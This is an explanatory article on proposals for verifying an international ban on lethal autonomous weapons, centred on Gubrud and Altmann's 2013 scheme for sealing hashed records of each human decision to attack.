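# Verification proposals for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2022

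## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and what verification means

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether to ban or restrict such weapons. Between 2013 and 2022 a few scientists and policy researchers studied how an international body could check that states were obeying a ban, if they agreed to one. The main proposal came from two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who wanted armed forces to seal a record of the human decision behind each attack.

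Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, start from a worry common to all arms agreements, that a party that broke the rules may have the upper hand in a war over one that kept them. Some treaties address this worry with inspectors, and others don't address it at all. Which approach would suit autonomous weapons depends partly on how they are defined, and people have defined them in several ways.

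### Kinds of weapon, and where the human stands

When Scharre and Horowitz (2015) wrote *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, there was no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, though the main definitions in use were similar. The US Department of Defense, in its directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy meets this definition. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it flies a search pattern until it detects an enemy radar and dives into it. The crew knows it will hit a radar, but not which one. Scharre and Horowitz could find no other weapon of that kind in service at the time.

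A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank candidates, time the shot and steer to impact by itself. The American AIM-120 air-to-air missile, which Lipton (2023) describes as a "fire and forget" munition, corrects its own course by radar after the pilot has picked the enemy aircraft and fired. A remotely operated weapon, such as the MQ-9 Reaper drone, is uncrewed, and a human commands its attacks over a communication link. The categories overlap, since a remotely operated drone can carry semi-autonomous missiles. Some very simple devices, such as landmines, select their targets with no human involved. Gubrud and Altmann would call these "automatic" and list them as exclusions from a treaty.

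Soldiers and campaigners also sort weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person orders that attack, while one with a human on the loop attacks by itself as a person watches and can stop it. The Aegis system on American warships and the land-based Patriot can both work the second way against incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defences. They also noted that the supervisor may be too slow to prevent a mistaken attack and able only to halt the system afterwards.

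A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon classes it as one. Human Rights Watch's report *Losing Humanity* (2012), which brought the issue to a wide public, treated a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to be meaningful. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often talk as if it did. Gubrud and Altmann would require one, except for some defences against incoming missiles and shells, which could operate under human supervision. They made no exception for attacks on people.

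Many campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", which means that a responsible person must understand and decide each use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to the Geneva delegates, describes the weapons it opposes as those that attack without such control. How much the person must understand is in dispute. Gubrud and Altmann propose a strict standard, under which commanders must hold fire unless they can tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. An article in Just Security objected that some proposed standards demand more control than armies have over the homing munitions they already use, to which nobody objects. That seems right about the strictest versions. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range decides to attack, but would fail Gubrud and Altmann's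 test because the pilot relies on a computer's interpretation of the radar return, plus altitude, speed and identification signals. By November 2024 the draft text in Geneva referred to "context-appropriate" control and judgement, which shifts the dispute to what counts as appropriate. Looser readings are easier to verify, because a record might show that somebody pressed a button, but it is much harder to show that they understood what they were shooting at.

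### The talks and the people around them

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Reuters reported that 128 states were taking part in the discussions (Le Poidevin, 2026). The states decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts has done the detailed work. Despite its name, the Group is open to every member state, and also to non-members, international organisations and campaigners. It can recommend measures, but the treaty's members make the decisions at their own meetings.

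Two outside bodies supplied much of the thinking on verification. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, is based in Geneva and has worked with diplomats and researchers since 1980, with funding from governments and foundations. ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is a group of scientists and other academics that published Gubrud and Altmann's paper. It is separate from the similarly named ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which also takes part in the debate. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper of June 2026, calls for a ban only on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, with limits on the rest.

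The dates below, except where another source appears, come from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

- 2013: The CCW's members agree on a mandate for an informal meeting of experts. ICRAC has published the Gubrud and Altmann paper in May.
- 2014 to 2016: Experts meet once a year. In 2016 the treaty's Fifth Review Conference sets up the Group of Governmental Experts.
- November 2017: The Group holds its first session and concludes that international humanitarian law, the law of war, applies fully to autonomous weapons.
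- 2018: The Group drafts a set of principles. Its members put forward four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, or no new measures.
- 2019: The CCW's members endorse the guiding principles. The four options stay as they were.
- 2020 and 2021: The Group cannot agree on a substantive report, and its chair issues a summary instead.
- 2022: After two sessions the Group adopts a short report, which restates that states answer for unlawful acts involving these weapons. In October, according to a reference in Carneal's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101*, 70 states deliver a joint statement at the UN General Assembly.

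At the end of 2022, some delegations still wanted a binding treaty and others saw no need for new law. The talks continued towards another review conference in November 2026. People who wrote about verification from 2013 to 2022 were therefore designing checks for a treaty that had no text, and they had to guess what it would forbid.

### Verification for treaties and verification for engineers

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook UNIDIR produced with the London research centre VERTIC, defines it this way, and a panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) used nearly the same words. Monitoring with cameras, seismometers and inspectors is only part of verification, because somebody must then judge whether the information shows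 a violation. UNIDIR lists three purposes: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting compliant states show that they are complying. Deterrence does not require perfect detection, because a government considering cheating cannot be sure how long it would go undetected.

The usual standard for effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, who gave it to the US Senate during the hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Nitze considered verification effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. This standard allows small breaches to go undetected. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister reviewed the six INF violations that the US government listed in 1993, which included disputed notifications and two missiles found at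 a base after they should have been gone. Hafemeister judged none of the six militarily significant, compared with the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union had destroyed. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also expose patterns of marginal violations before they become dangerous.

An inquiry into how an army carried out an attack can begin only once the attack is over. If a surprise use of autonomous weapons decided a war in its first days, a correct finding months later would not meet Nitze's standard. A late finding might still be worth having. UNIDIR's handbook treats detection after the event as essential because it can help the other parties mount a response.

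Nitze's standard also leaves each government to decide what counts as significant. Ola Dahlman, who chaired the scientific experts for the nuclear test ban, wrote in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010) that adequacy is "in the eye of the beholder". During the test-ban negotiations somebody suggested that adequate verification is whatever satisfies all concerned. This nearly describes the procedure in a forum that works by consensus, where the most suspicious government can hold out for more checks and the most secretive one for fewer.

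Engineers use "verification" in a different sense. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the version of the directive in force when Gubrud and Altmann wrote, requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation". Here the owner of a weapon tests whether it works as designed, and tests it again after any change to the software. Both senses occur often enough in writing about autonomous weapons that *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) warns readers about the confusion. An army could test an autonomous weapon thoroughly, find that it works as intended, and still be in breach of a treaty that bans it. From here on, "verification" refers to the treaty sense and "testing" to what the engineers do.

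### What earlier treaties did

Gubrud and Altmann did not assume that a ban needs inspectors. Protocol IV of the CCW, which bans blinding laser weapons, contains no compliance measures, yet states have generally respected it. The same is true of the 1899 ban on "dumdum" bullets, which expand in the body, and of the CCW's ban on weapons whose fragments do not show up on x-rays. The ICRC cites the laser protocol as proof that states can outlaw a weapon before its use has spread.

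The laser ban has a weakness as a model for autonomous weapons, though. How much verification states want depends partly on the weapon's military importance and on how hard it is to tell forbidden systems from permitted ones. Gubrud and Altmann expected some autonomous weapons to matter a great deal, especially swarms built to attack major weapon systems, and they thought the legal line would be easy to cross. They concluded that a ban would need strong measures. Still, states have sometimes accepted a ban on a far more dangerous weapon without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime, but a state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council.

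The treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions go further. Member states report how many banned weapons they still hold and are destroying, pass laws that punish violations, and meet to review progress. The treaties also provide for inquiries into suspected breaches. Non-governmental organisations do much of the remaining work through the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as in practice the treaty's independent verification mechanism. This works partly because visitors can find a mine in the ground and recognise it. Similar monitoring would be harder for autonomous weapons, because a missile crater looks the same whether a person or a computer chose the target.

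The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. States declare their stocks and relevant factories, and the organisation's inspectors visit storage sites, destruction plants and parts of the civilian chemical industry. Dahlman observed that confirming a declaration is correct is fairly straightforward, but that establishing it is complete, with nothing hidden elsewhere, is much harder. The convention also allows a member to demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site. No member had done so by 2010, although some had voiced suspicions, and Dahlman took this as a sign that the political threshold for demanding one was high.

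Gubrud and Altmann borrowed from both models. They wanted a treaty organization with inspectors and technical staff, plus an independent monitor run by campaigners.

### Seals and hashes

Inspectors cannot guard everything they have checked, so they use tamper-evident seals, which reveal interference but do not prevent it. An inspector closes a container with a seal, notes the seal's identifying marks and leaves. Anyone with a pair of pliers may be able to break the seal, but nobody should be able to repair it so well that the inspector misses the damage on the next visit.

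A hash does the same job for a computer file. It is a short code that a published mathematical procedure computes from the file's contents. One widely used procedure, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, the ones and zeros of computer storage. People usually write the result with 16 symbols, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Each symbol stands for four bits, so the code fills 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Mittelsteadt ran the whole Book of Genesis, 39,808 words, through SHA-256 and got 64 characters. A single word gives just as many. Here are the hashes of "hello" and "Hello":

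```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

In standard text encoding, a small h and a capital H differ by one bit. Yet the hash codes of two texts that differ only in that letter match in just three of their 64 positions, about as many as two random codes would. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect, and it means that even a small edit to a file produces a very different code.

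Under a treaty, a state would compute the hash of a secret file and give inspectors the 64-character result, keeping the file itself. If a dispute arose later, the state would produce the file, and the inspectors would compute its hash and compare the two. The same file always gives the same hash, so a mismatch would mean that somebody had altered or replaced the file. A forger would need a different file with the same hash, and there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible hashes, a number of 78 digits. Until the state produced the file, the inspectors would learn nothing about its contents, because no known method recovers a file from its hash. This protection assumes that nobody can guess the file. Anyone who suspects that the secret is the word "hello" can hash the word and check, but nobody could guess several minutes of video.

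Researchers have found serious weaknesses in some hash procedures that reputable bodies once endorsed, so a treaty that relied on one would need a way to replace it. Mittelsteadt thought a break in the best current procedures extremely unlikely. Even with better mathematics, a hash can only show whether a file has changed since the hash was computed. It cannot show whether the file was already false by then.

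## The 2013 argument that autonomy in software cannot be found by inspection

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann ruled out searching weapons for a hidden autonomous mode, and they did it in a single sentence. Verifying that software contains no such option was "virtually impossible", they wrote, and governments would find the attempt far too intrusive. They gave little of the reasoning there. The rest is scattered through what one or both of them published between 2014 and 2024. Put together, the argument runs like this:

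1. The same vehicle can attack on a person's remote command or on the command of its own computer.
2. The difference between the two lies in the software.
3. No state will show inspectors the software that runs its weapons, and inspectors who saw it might not understand it.
4. Once the inspectors had cleared a program and left, the state could replace it.
5. So nobody can confirm in advance that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode.

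The 2013 argument is a practical one about what governments will tolerate and how fast programs change. Inspectors might find a forbidden mode by luck, but finding none would prove very little. Secrecy and replacement are separate obstacles, and any defense of inspection has to address both. A state could show inspectors all of its software and change it the next day, or it could freeze its software and refuse to show it.

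### What shows on the outside

A semi-autonomous weapon can already do almost everything except decide to attack. Gubrud and Altmann thought that making one fully autonomous might take only the flip of a software switch. A remotely operated drone would need more work, but one that already carried good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only a new program. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, suggested that autonomy might be little more than a checkbox on a screen. They concluded that existing verification methods, which count weapons or measure their features, would be useless here.

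The one exception is a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a communication link to an operator, which has no obvious way of receiving a human order to attack. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post on ICRAC's website, Gubrud (2014) accepted that one could reasonably infer that such a vehicle was meant to operate autonomously. But Gubrud pointed out that a vehicle with a cockpit or a link may still be able to attack by itself. A state could therefore hide an autonomous mode just by keeping the communication link.

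The weapon's computer might also offer evidence. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggested that the absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. The presence of one would not prove autonomy, since a drone that attacks only on human orders can use the same chip. Even the absence of a chip seems weaker evidence than Kallenborn allows. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer thought it was already feasible to make a combat drone fire in response to a simple pattern-recognising algorithm, and such an algorithm may run on an ordinary processor. Inspecting hardware can therefore identify some autonomous weapons and probably rule out autonomy in some very basic drones. The claim that the difference lies in the software holds up well for the large class in between, which have a radio, a camera and a capable computer.

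### Reading the program, and replacing it

The idea that states would refuse to open their software is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Gubrud reported that people often said this when the Geneva talks began. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, gave the general reason: openness that might calm a rival can also reveal weaknesses in a state's own forces. With targeting software, for example, an enemy who knew how a missile distinguished tanks from lorries could disguise its tanks accordingly.

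Earlier inspectors had ways around this problem. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped the number of tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons that its members could keep in Europe. Inspectors sometimes had to check that an armoured vehicle could not carry an infantry squad. Under the treaty's *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, they could require the crew to open the doors and could look in from outside, while the host covered sensitive equipment. This worked because the inspectors needed to see the seats, not the electronics that the host wanted to hide. Covering part of a targeting program is harder, because inspectors need to see the code that selects targets, which is also what the state most wants to hide. In 2021 Mittelsteadt replied that inspectors need to see only part of the software.

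Gubrud also worried that inspectors might not understand the software they were shown. Even clearly written and well-documented software can be very hard to interpret, and a state could deliberately obscure or encrypt it. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on the inspectors' skill and tools, which could improve. Good analysts with the complete code might reach a fairly confident judgement about a program.

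However, the judgement would apply only to the program examined. The 2013 paper did not mention that a state could swap the program after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer added in 2017 that a state could change the software back within minutes. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems – Dangers and Need for an International Prohibition* (2019), Altmann repeated the point and called it "inconceivable" that states would open their weapon-control software to inspection at all.

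A hash would be of limited help. Inspectors could record the hash of a program they had cleared and compare it with the hash of the program they found on their next visit. A match would show only that the cleared program was in the weapon on both days. The owner could load a different program after the first visit and restore the old one before the second. To rule this out, inspectors would have to monitor the weapon's computer continuously, even in wartime, and a government that objected to a single inspection of its software would presumably object to that even more.

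### Trials that would be hard to hide

Gubrud and Altmann argued that a state would still struggle to build a powerful autonomous force in secret, because the systems would probably need extensive development and testing under full autonomous control, perhaps with people supervising. Work on that scale would be hard to conceal, especially once a treaty had made it illegal. Their proposed treaty would also require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them, so a secret programme would have to keep many people quiet.

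This matters for Nitze's standard, which requires a warning early enough to respond. If a violation takes years of trials, other states have years to notice it, but many of the trials would be legal. A treaty of the kind Gubrud and Altmann proposed would let a state test drones that find, track and rank targets, provided that an operator approved each attack. The state could develop nearly everything it needed this way, and either leave attacks without approval untested or test them on a small scale. Satellite images of the range would show drones flying and targets exploding whether or not an operator had approved the attacks. The exemption for defences against incoming missiles would give a state another lawful reason to work on machines that fire by themselves.

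Simple weapons need much less testing. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home and that a basic autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. Altmann and Sauer expected crude versions to fall short of a professional army's standards for reliability and compliance with the law of war, which would bother some governments less than others. A few crude weapons would hardly be a militarily significant violation in Nitze's sense, but Kallenborn reports that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones. Adding a crude autonomous mode to a fleet of that size could be significant, and it would require no new factory and perhaps no conspicuous trials. Gubrud and Altmann's point about testing therefore seems strongest for complex new systems, such as coordinated swarms, and weak for a software update to drones that a state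 already owns legally.

### The ban that inspectors could have checked

Inspectors would have a much easier job if a treaty banned all armed uncrewed vehicles, including those under human command. Gubrud and Altmann called such a ban straightforward to verify. Most of these vehicles have no room for a crew, so inspectors visiting a base could easily tell them from piloted ones. They would then check whether the vehicles could carry weapons. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) lists bomb bays, machine guns, and hard points (the fittings under an aircraft's wings or fuselage that hold bombs and missiles) as features to look for. Observers could also attend military exercises, as they did under the CFE Treaty.

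That treaty had already dealt with a similar problem. It counted training aircraft that could carry weapons, such as the MiG-21U, as combat aircraft. Under a *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions*, a state could take up to 550 of them off its count if it permanently disarmed them. The state had to remove the special hard points, launching devices, aiming equipment and weapon-control panels, and pull out the wiring or, where that was impractical, cut sections out of it. It also had to send the other members photographs of each component's location before and after removal. They could inspect the disarmed aircraft, and according to the treaty's *Article-by-Article Analysis* the host could neither refuse these inspections nor limit them by quota. If another member raised a doubt within 30 days, the aircraft stayed on the count until the parties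 had resolved it.

To rearm these trainers, a state would have had to refit and rewire them, and inspectors could later have found the work. By contrast, a state can reinstall software in minutes and leave no visible trace on the airframe. The wider ban would have avoided most of the argument about software, because a drone without weapons cannot attack with them, whatever program it runs.

The comparison is imperfect because the CFE procedures suited large aircraft with obvious places for weapons. A small drone with an explosive charge packed inside has no bomb bay or hard point to find, and an unarmed one may look just like it. A ban on uncrewed vehicles would also miss a piloted aircraft with a hidden autonomous mode, a possibility that Gubrud's remark about cockpits allows for. Still, these gaps are narrower than the one left by a treaty that permits armed drones and forbids only some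 of the programs they could run.

By 2024 Altmann still thought the wider ban would be best, both for verification and for international security, but wrote that "this train has left the station". Around 40 countries had armed drones and about 30 were developing or producing their own, and too many of them would refuse to give them up. Altmann and Sauer had put the number of countries with armed drones at two in 2001 and ten in 2016, and Altmann's 2019 article put it at about 30. The number was clearly rising, but the growth from ten to 30 in three years may be partly due to looser counting, since the data set behind the 2016 figure soon listed 28 countries by including some with only development programmes or demonstrators. ICRAC had never made the wider ban its main demand. Its *Mission Statement* (2009) called for discussion of banning autonomous weapons, but only of limiting the range,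 armament and deployment of remotely operated ones.

Altmann thought a ban on autonomous weapons still had a chance because, apart from short-range defences, armies did not yet depend on weapons that search an area and attack by themselves, although early models might have been used in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023. Governments might therefore still accept such a ban, but it would be hard to verify because inspectors cannot find autonomy in software. The ban that inspectors could check most easily was politically out of reach.

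### From the weapon to the attack

Gubrud published the post in 2014, the year of the first experts' meeting in Geneva. People in the talks had begun to ask whether anyone could verify a ban, and Gubrud wanted to answer before "unverifiable" became a stock objection. He conceded most of the case against inspection, writing that it may be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons as such. But he thought it might well be possible to verify that an accountable person had controlled and decided each use of force.

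The idea of regulating the decision to use force predates the 2013 paper. In October 2010 most participants at an expert workshop in Berlin endorsed a statement, which ICRAC publishes with its founding declaration, that at least one person must be personally responsible and legally accountable for every such decision. The signatories, including Gubrud and Altmann, called this principle verifiable, but the statement did not explain how to verify it. The 2013 paper proposed verifying it with a sealed record of the operator's order. The 2014 post then drew on the growing interest in meaningful human control to explain why checking the order could work even though checking the weapon could not.

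To certify that a drone cannot attack by itself, an inspector has to rule out everything that any program might make it do, including programs that nobody has installed yet. An investigator who asks whether a person ordered a particular attack is asking about one past event, which may have left evidence. The investigator does not have to read the software or establish whether the drone could also have attacked by itself. The owner could try to falsify the evidence, but cannot change the event by loading a different program afterward.

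The law of war often regulates what soldiers do with their weapons. Soldiers may not shoot civilians, for example, and nobody tries to enforce that rule by certifying that rifles are incapable of it. Altmann and Sauer made a related point about the ban on blinding lasers, which protects soldiers' eyes but lets armies use lasers for other purposes. They thought a ban on autonomous weapons should likewise prohibit a military practice, since there would be no distinct stockpile to count.

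Gubrud still wanted to ban the weapons themselves, with some exceptions, and the treaty sketched in 2013 would forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile weapons "capable of" autonomous attack. An army that installed a dormant autonomous mode in its drones would break that rule at once, but investigators examining its past attacks would find nothing wrong until it used the mode. Gubrud expected visits to bases and factories, together with each state's own intelligence, to reveal any preparations large enough to be a strategic threat, and thought the risk of exposure would deter the rest. Gubrud and Altmann were more cautious in the 2013 paper. They judged their measures sufficient for autonomous weapons aimed at people and at non-strategic military targets, but accepted that strategic threats might require stronger measures, which they left to later additions to the treaty.

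## The 2013 proposal: a sealed record of each human decision to attack

Gubrud and Altmann set out their scheme in an eight-page paper published by ICRAC on 31 May 2013. The technical part takes up about a page and a half. Sauer (2013) called it a "first conceptual sketch" in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*, the announcement on the group's website, and Gubrud and Altmann were just as modest about it. Much of the rest of the paper describes the accompanying treaty, which would specify which weapons need recording equipment, who collects the results and when anyone may ask to see a recording.

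### The treaty behind the records

Gubrud (2012), in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, suggested that the rule "machines shall not decide to kill" could be the "kernel" of a convention on robotic weapons. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) expanded this rule into a set of principles: people must always control the use of violent force, the decision to use it is a human responsibility, and everyone has a right not to suffer force or coercion because a machine decided on it. They wanted armies to teach these principles to their officers and soldiers.

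A state that joined would have three main obligations:

- It must not develop, test, produce, stockpile, deploy, transfer or use weapons capable of selecting and engaging targets autonomously, or broker their transfer.
- It must not permit any machine under its jurisdiction to select and engage targets autonomously. This would presumably cover police forces and private companies as well as the army.
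- Whenever a robotic weapon under its control uses force, lethal or not, it must ensure that a person selected the target and decided to attack, and that this person is accountable for the decision.

The sealed records serve to check only the duty to have a person decide each attack.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed that states begin by declaring that they renounced fully autonomous weapons, which would set a norm and gain time before an arms race began. The treaty would include a procedure for adding more detailed limits as people learned what such weapons could do. Each state would pass laws to punish violations. It would also declare any existing autonomous weapons it would destroy and any programmes it would end.

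The treaty organization would install and inspect the technical safeguards, build its own expertise on autonomous weapons, help states consult each other about suspicions, and investigate when it had a mandate. A state with a serious worry could also raise it privately with the suspected government or take it to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the state could leave the treaty, though Gubrud and Altmann warned that this would be very provocative.

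### Which weapons it would cover

Gubrud and Altmann left the definition of an autonomous weapon open and offered negotiators two approaches. Negotiators could measure how complex a weapon's information processing is and call the weapon autonomous above some threshold. Or they could list the steps of an attack, such as finding, identifying, choosing and engaging a target, and ask which the weapon performs without a person. A weapon that performed all of them would be fully autonomous. The second approach would require negotiators to name the simple devices they excluded as "automatic". For Gubrud and Altmann, these included mines, heat-seeking missiles and proximity fuses, which set off a shell when it comes close to something.

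Defences against incoming missiles and shells need a different kind of exception because they are not simple. Altmann (2019), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, a written statement for a subcommittee of the German parliament, explained that a treaty that defines autonomous weapons by what they do, as the ICRC does, would ban a ship's automatic gun unless the text expressly permitted it.

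The 2013 paper suggested strict conditions for permitting such a defence. The system would have to protect a place or vehicle with people in it against projectiles that arrive too fast for a person to respond, and an accountable person would have to supervise it. Whenever there was time for a human decision, the system would have to hold its fire for as long as it safely could. It would also have to give the supervisor as much information and time as possible to stop a mistaken shot. It could never select people as targets.

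Gubrud and Altmann had studied the American rules closely, and their exception resembles one in the directive the Department of Defense had issued six months earlier. The directive lets supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. Like the proposal, it forbids these weapons to select humans as targets. But it does not limit them to firing at projectiles, so a supervised gun could presumably fire on attacking boats or aircraft. It also lets three senior officials approve autonomous weapons outside these limits. The treaty would allow no such approvals, so a state that wanted a new exception would have to persuade the other members to add it.

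A state would have to register all its remotely operated weapons with the treaty organization. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted safeguards on the permitted defences and on semi-autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them. Taken literally, this is a very large group. The Pentagon's definition includes "fire and forget" missiles, so a pilot who launched one from an ordinary fighter would also need to leave a sealed record. However, the paper describes recording equipment only for a remote operator's console and the uncrewed weapon it controls. It is also unclear what the record would contain for the permitted defences, since nobody orders each shot. In 2024 Altmann still listed the inclusion of these defences as a matter for research.

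### What the operator has to do

A record of a human decision is useful only if the decision takes a form that somebody can record. Gubrud and Altmann found the American directive vague on this point. It requires an operator to "select" the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon and defines selection as determining that a target "is to be engaged". Gubrud and Altmann asked whether the operator has to move a cursor over the target, whether saying "Go" is enough if the screen shows only one group of possible targets, and whether a conscious thought could count if a device reads brain signals.

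Gubrud and Altmann proposed that the treaty set standards for the weapon's controls. To order an attack, the operator would have to take an unmistakable and undeniable action. If the weapon presented several possible targets, the operator would have to pick one with a separate action of the same kind. The system might also require confirmation before carrying out the order. The treaty might forbid control by brain signals, whose tactical advantages they thought people had greatly exaggerated. Such a rule would also suit the recording scheme, because a camera cannot film a thought the way it can film a hand on a switch.

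A commander and an operator share the responsibility, though one person may fill both roles. The commander authorises the attack and must have enough information to judge whether it is lawful. The operator controls the weapon and would have to refuse to use it if its controls made unintended attacks more than a remote possibility. Neither of them could later blame the machine's limitations.

### Recording and sealing the order

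Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a particular command. They aimed instead for a trail of evidence that would be hard to forge. At the console, the equipment would record:

- the video and other data that the operator saw;
- a view from a camera that takes in the operator's hands on the controls and the operator's view of the console;
- the commands as the console received them;
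- codes that identify the operator and the commander.

The identity codes might be stored in encrypted form on physical keys. The weapon would not work without the keys, and the operator and commander would each have to keep control of their own key at all times. Like a signature, a key would connect a named person with the order, although that person could lend or lose it.

A console may run for hours between attacks, so the scheme seals only the part of the recording that starts shortly before the operator selects the target and includes the commands to select and to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call this the primary record of the engagement. They do not specify how long it should be, which matters because a few seconds might show only a finger on a button, while several minutes could show what the operator had been looking at.

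The state keeps the primary record. A separate device next to the console, called the glass box, stores the time of the operator's command to attack and the record's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Together, the time and the hash form the use-of-force identifier. The device's name is a play on "black box", since everyone would know how its hardware and software worked. A state could therefore check that the device was not spying on it, and inspectors could check that it was not producing false codes.

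In symbols, let *R* be the primary record, *H* the procedure that computes a hash, and *t*<sub>c</sub> the time of the command. The use-of-force identifier is then the pair

```
UFI = (H(R), t_c)
```

The identifier contains no video, no names and no coordinates.

### The box on the weapon

A genuine console record would not prove that the operator's command caused the attack, because a drone hundreds of kilometres away might have attacked autonomously while the operator pressed the button. Gubrud and Altmann therefore suggested also putting a glass box on each remotely operated weapon, to connect the console record to the weapon's action.

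This box would detect when the weapon launched a missile or fired a gun, using its own sensor, a signal from the weapon, or both. A separate sensor seems safer, because a state that had tampered with the weapon's software could also stop the weapon from reporting a shot. The box would store the time of firing, *t*<sub>f</sub>, and a hash of data that the weapon had generated. The weapon would keep those data until the state downloaded them into its own files.

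Immediately after the engagement, the console's glass box would send the use-of-force identifier over the weapon's ordinary communication link to the glass box on board the weapon, which would store a copy. The copy is meant to show that this weapon and this console were in contact at the time of the attack. It plays no part in authorising the shot and may well arrive after the missile has been launched. The console cannot compute the hash until the operator has given the command, because the command is part of the record.

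The order of the two times matters more, because if the weapon fired before the operator's command, something else caused it to fire.

### From collection to inquiry

Inspectors from the treaty organization would visit periodically to check that the glass boxes were working and correctly installed, and to download what the boxes had stored since the last visit. The identifiers would go into the organization's database, and the recordings would stay with the state.

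Most of the recordings would never leave it. The organization would ask for one only when there was enough evidence to suspect that a weapon had attacked illegally by itself. In a post of April 2014, Gubrud added that it might also make a set number of random checks. The state would then produce the file, which we can call *R′* because nobody yet knows whether it is the original. The investigators would make two comparisons:

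```
H(R′) = H(R)     the record is the one that the console sealed
t_c < t_f        the command came before the shot
```

They compute the left-hand side of the first line from the file they are examining and compare it with the right-hand side, which they take from their own database. They can do the same with the weapon's data, and check that the identifier from the weapon's box matches the one from the console. Watching the video makes sense only after these checks.

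A state might want to show investigators as little as possible even at this stage. Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013 that it could hand over the record in encrypted form, and Altmann and Sauer repeated this in 2017. The glass box would then have to hash the encrypted file, so that investigators could confirm it was the original before anyone unlocked it. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted the state to be able to reveal "verified details" selectively. A single hash makes that awkward, because investigators need the whole file to recompute it. Either the state would have to let a few trusted people examine the complete record and report on parts of it, or the console would have to seal the video, the commands and the identity codes separately, and the 2013 paper does not specify which.

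### An invented engagement

The attack, clock times and hash codes in the following example are made up. The paper gives no clock times, and the hash codes are shortened from 64 characters to eight.

On 12 March an operator at a distant base is flying an armed drone near a fuel depot. The console seals a two-minute segment of the record. A signal takes 1.2 seconds to reach the drone, within the delay of up to a few seconds that Altmann and Sauer mention for remote control. The missile takes another 0.3 seconds to leave its rail.

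| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:01:58.4 | The slice begins |
| 14:02:10.0 | Three lorries appear on the operator's screen |
| 14:03:40.0 | The commander approves an attack on the middle lorry |
| 14:03:52.0 | The operator selects that lorry |
| 14:03:58.4 | The operator presses the firing control, and the slice ends |
| 14:03:59.9 | The missile leaves the drone |
| 14:04:00.6 | The console's glass box has stored the identifier and sends it |
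| 14:04:01.8 | The identifier reaches the glass box on the drone |

The console's box now holds the identifier (9c41e7b2, 14:03:58.4). The drone's box holds the firing time (14:03:59.9), a hash of the drone's own data (5e07ad38), and a copy of the identifier. The air force files the two-minute record with its other recordings. In early June, inspectors visit the two bases and download the contents of both boxes.

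In August a neighbouring government complains that no operator could have ordered the attack, because its forces were jamming the drone's radio link that afternoon. It offers its radio logs as evidence. The treaty organization finds the complaint serious enough to ask for the record. Its investigators run the file through the hash procedure and get 9c41e7b2, the code they have held since June. The command came 1.5 seconds before the missile left the drone. The drone's data still produce 5e07ad38, and the drone's box holds the same identifier as the console's.

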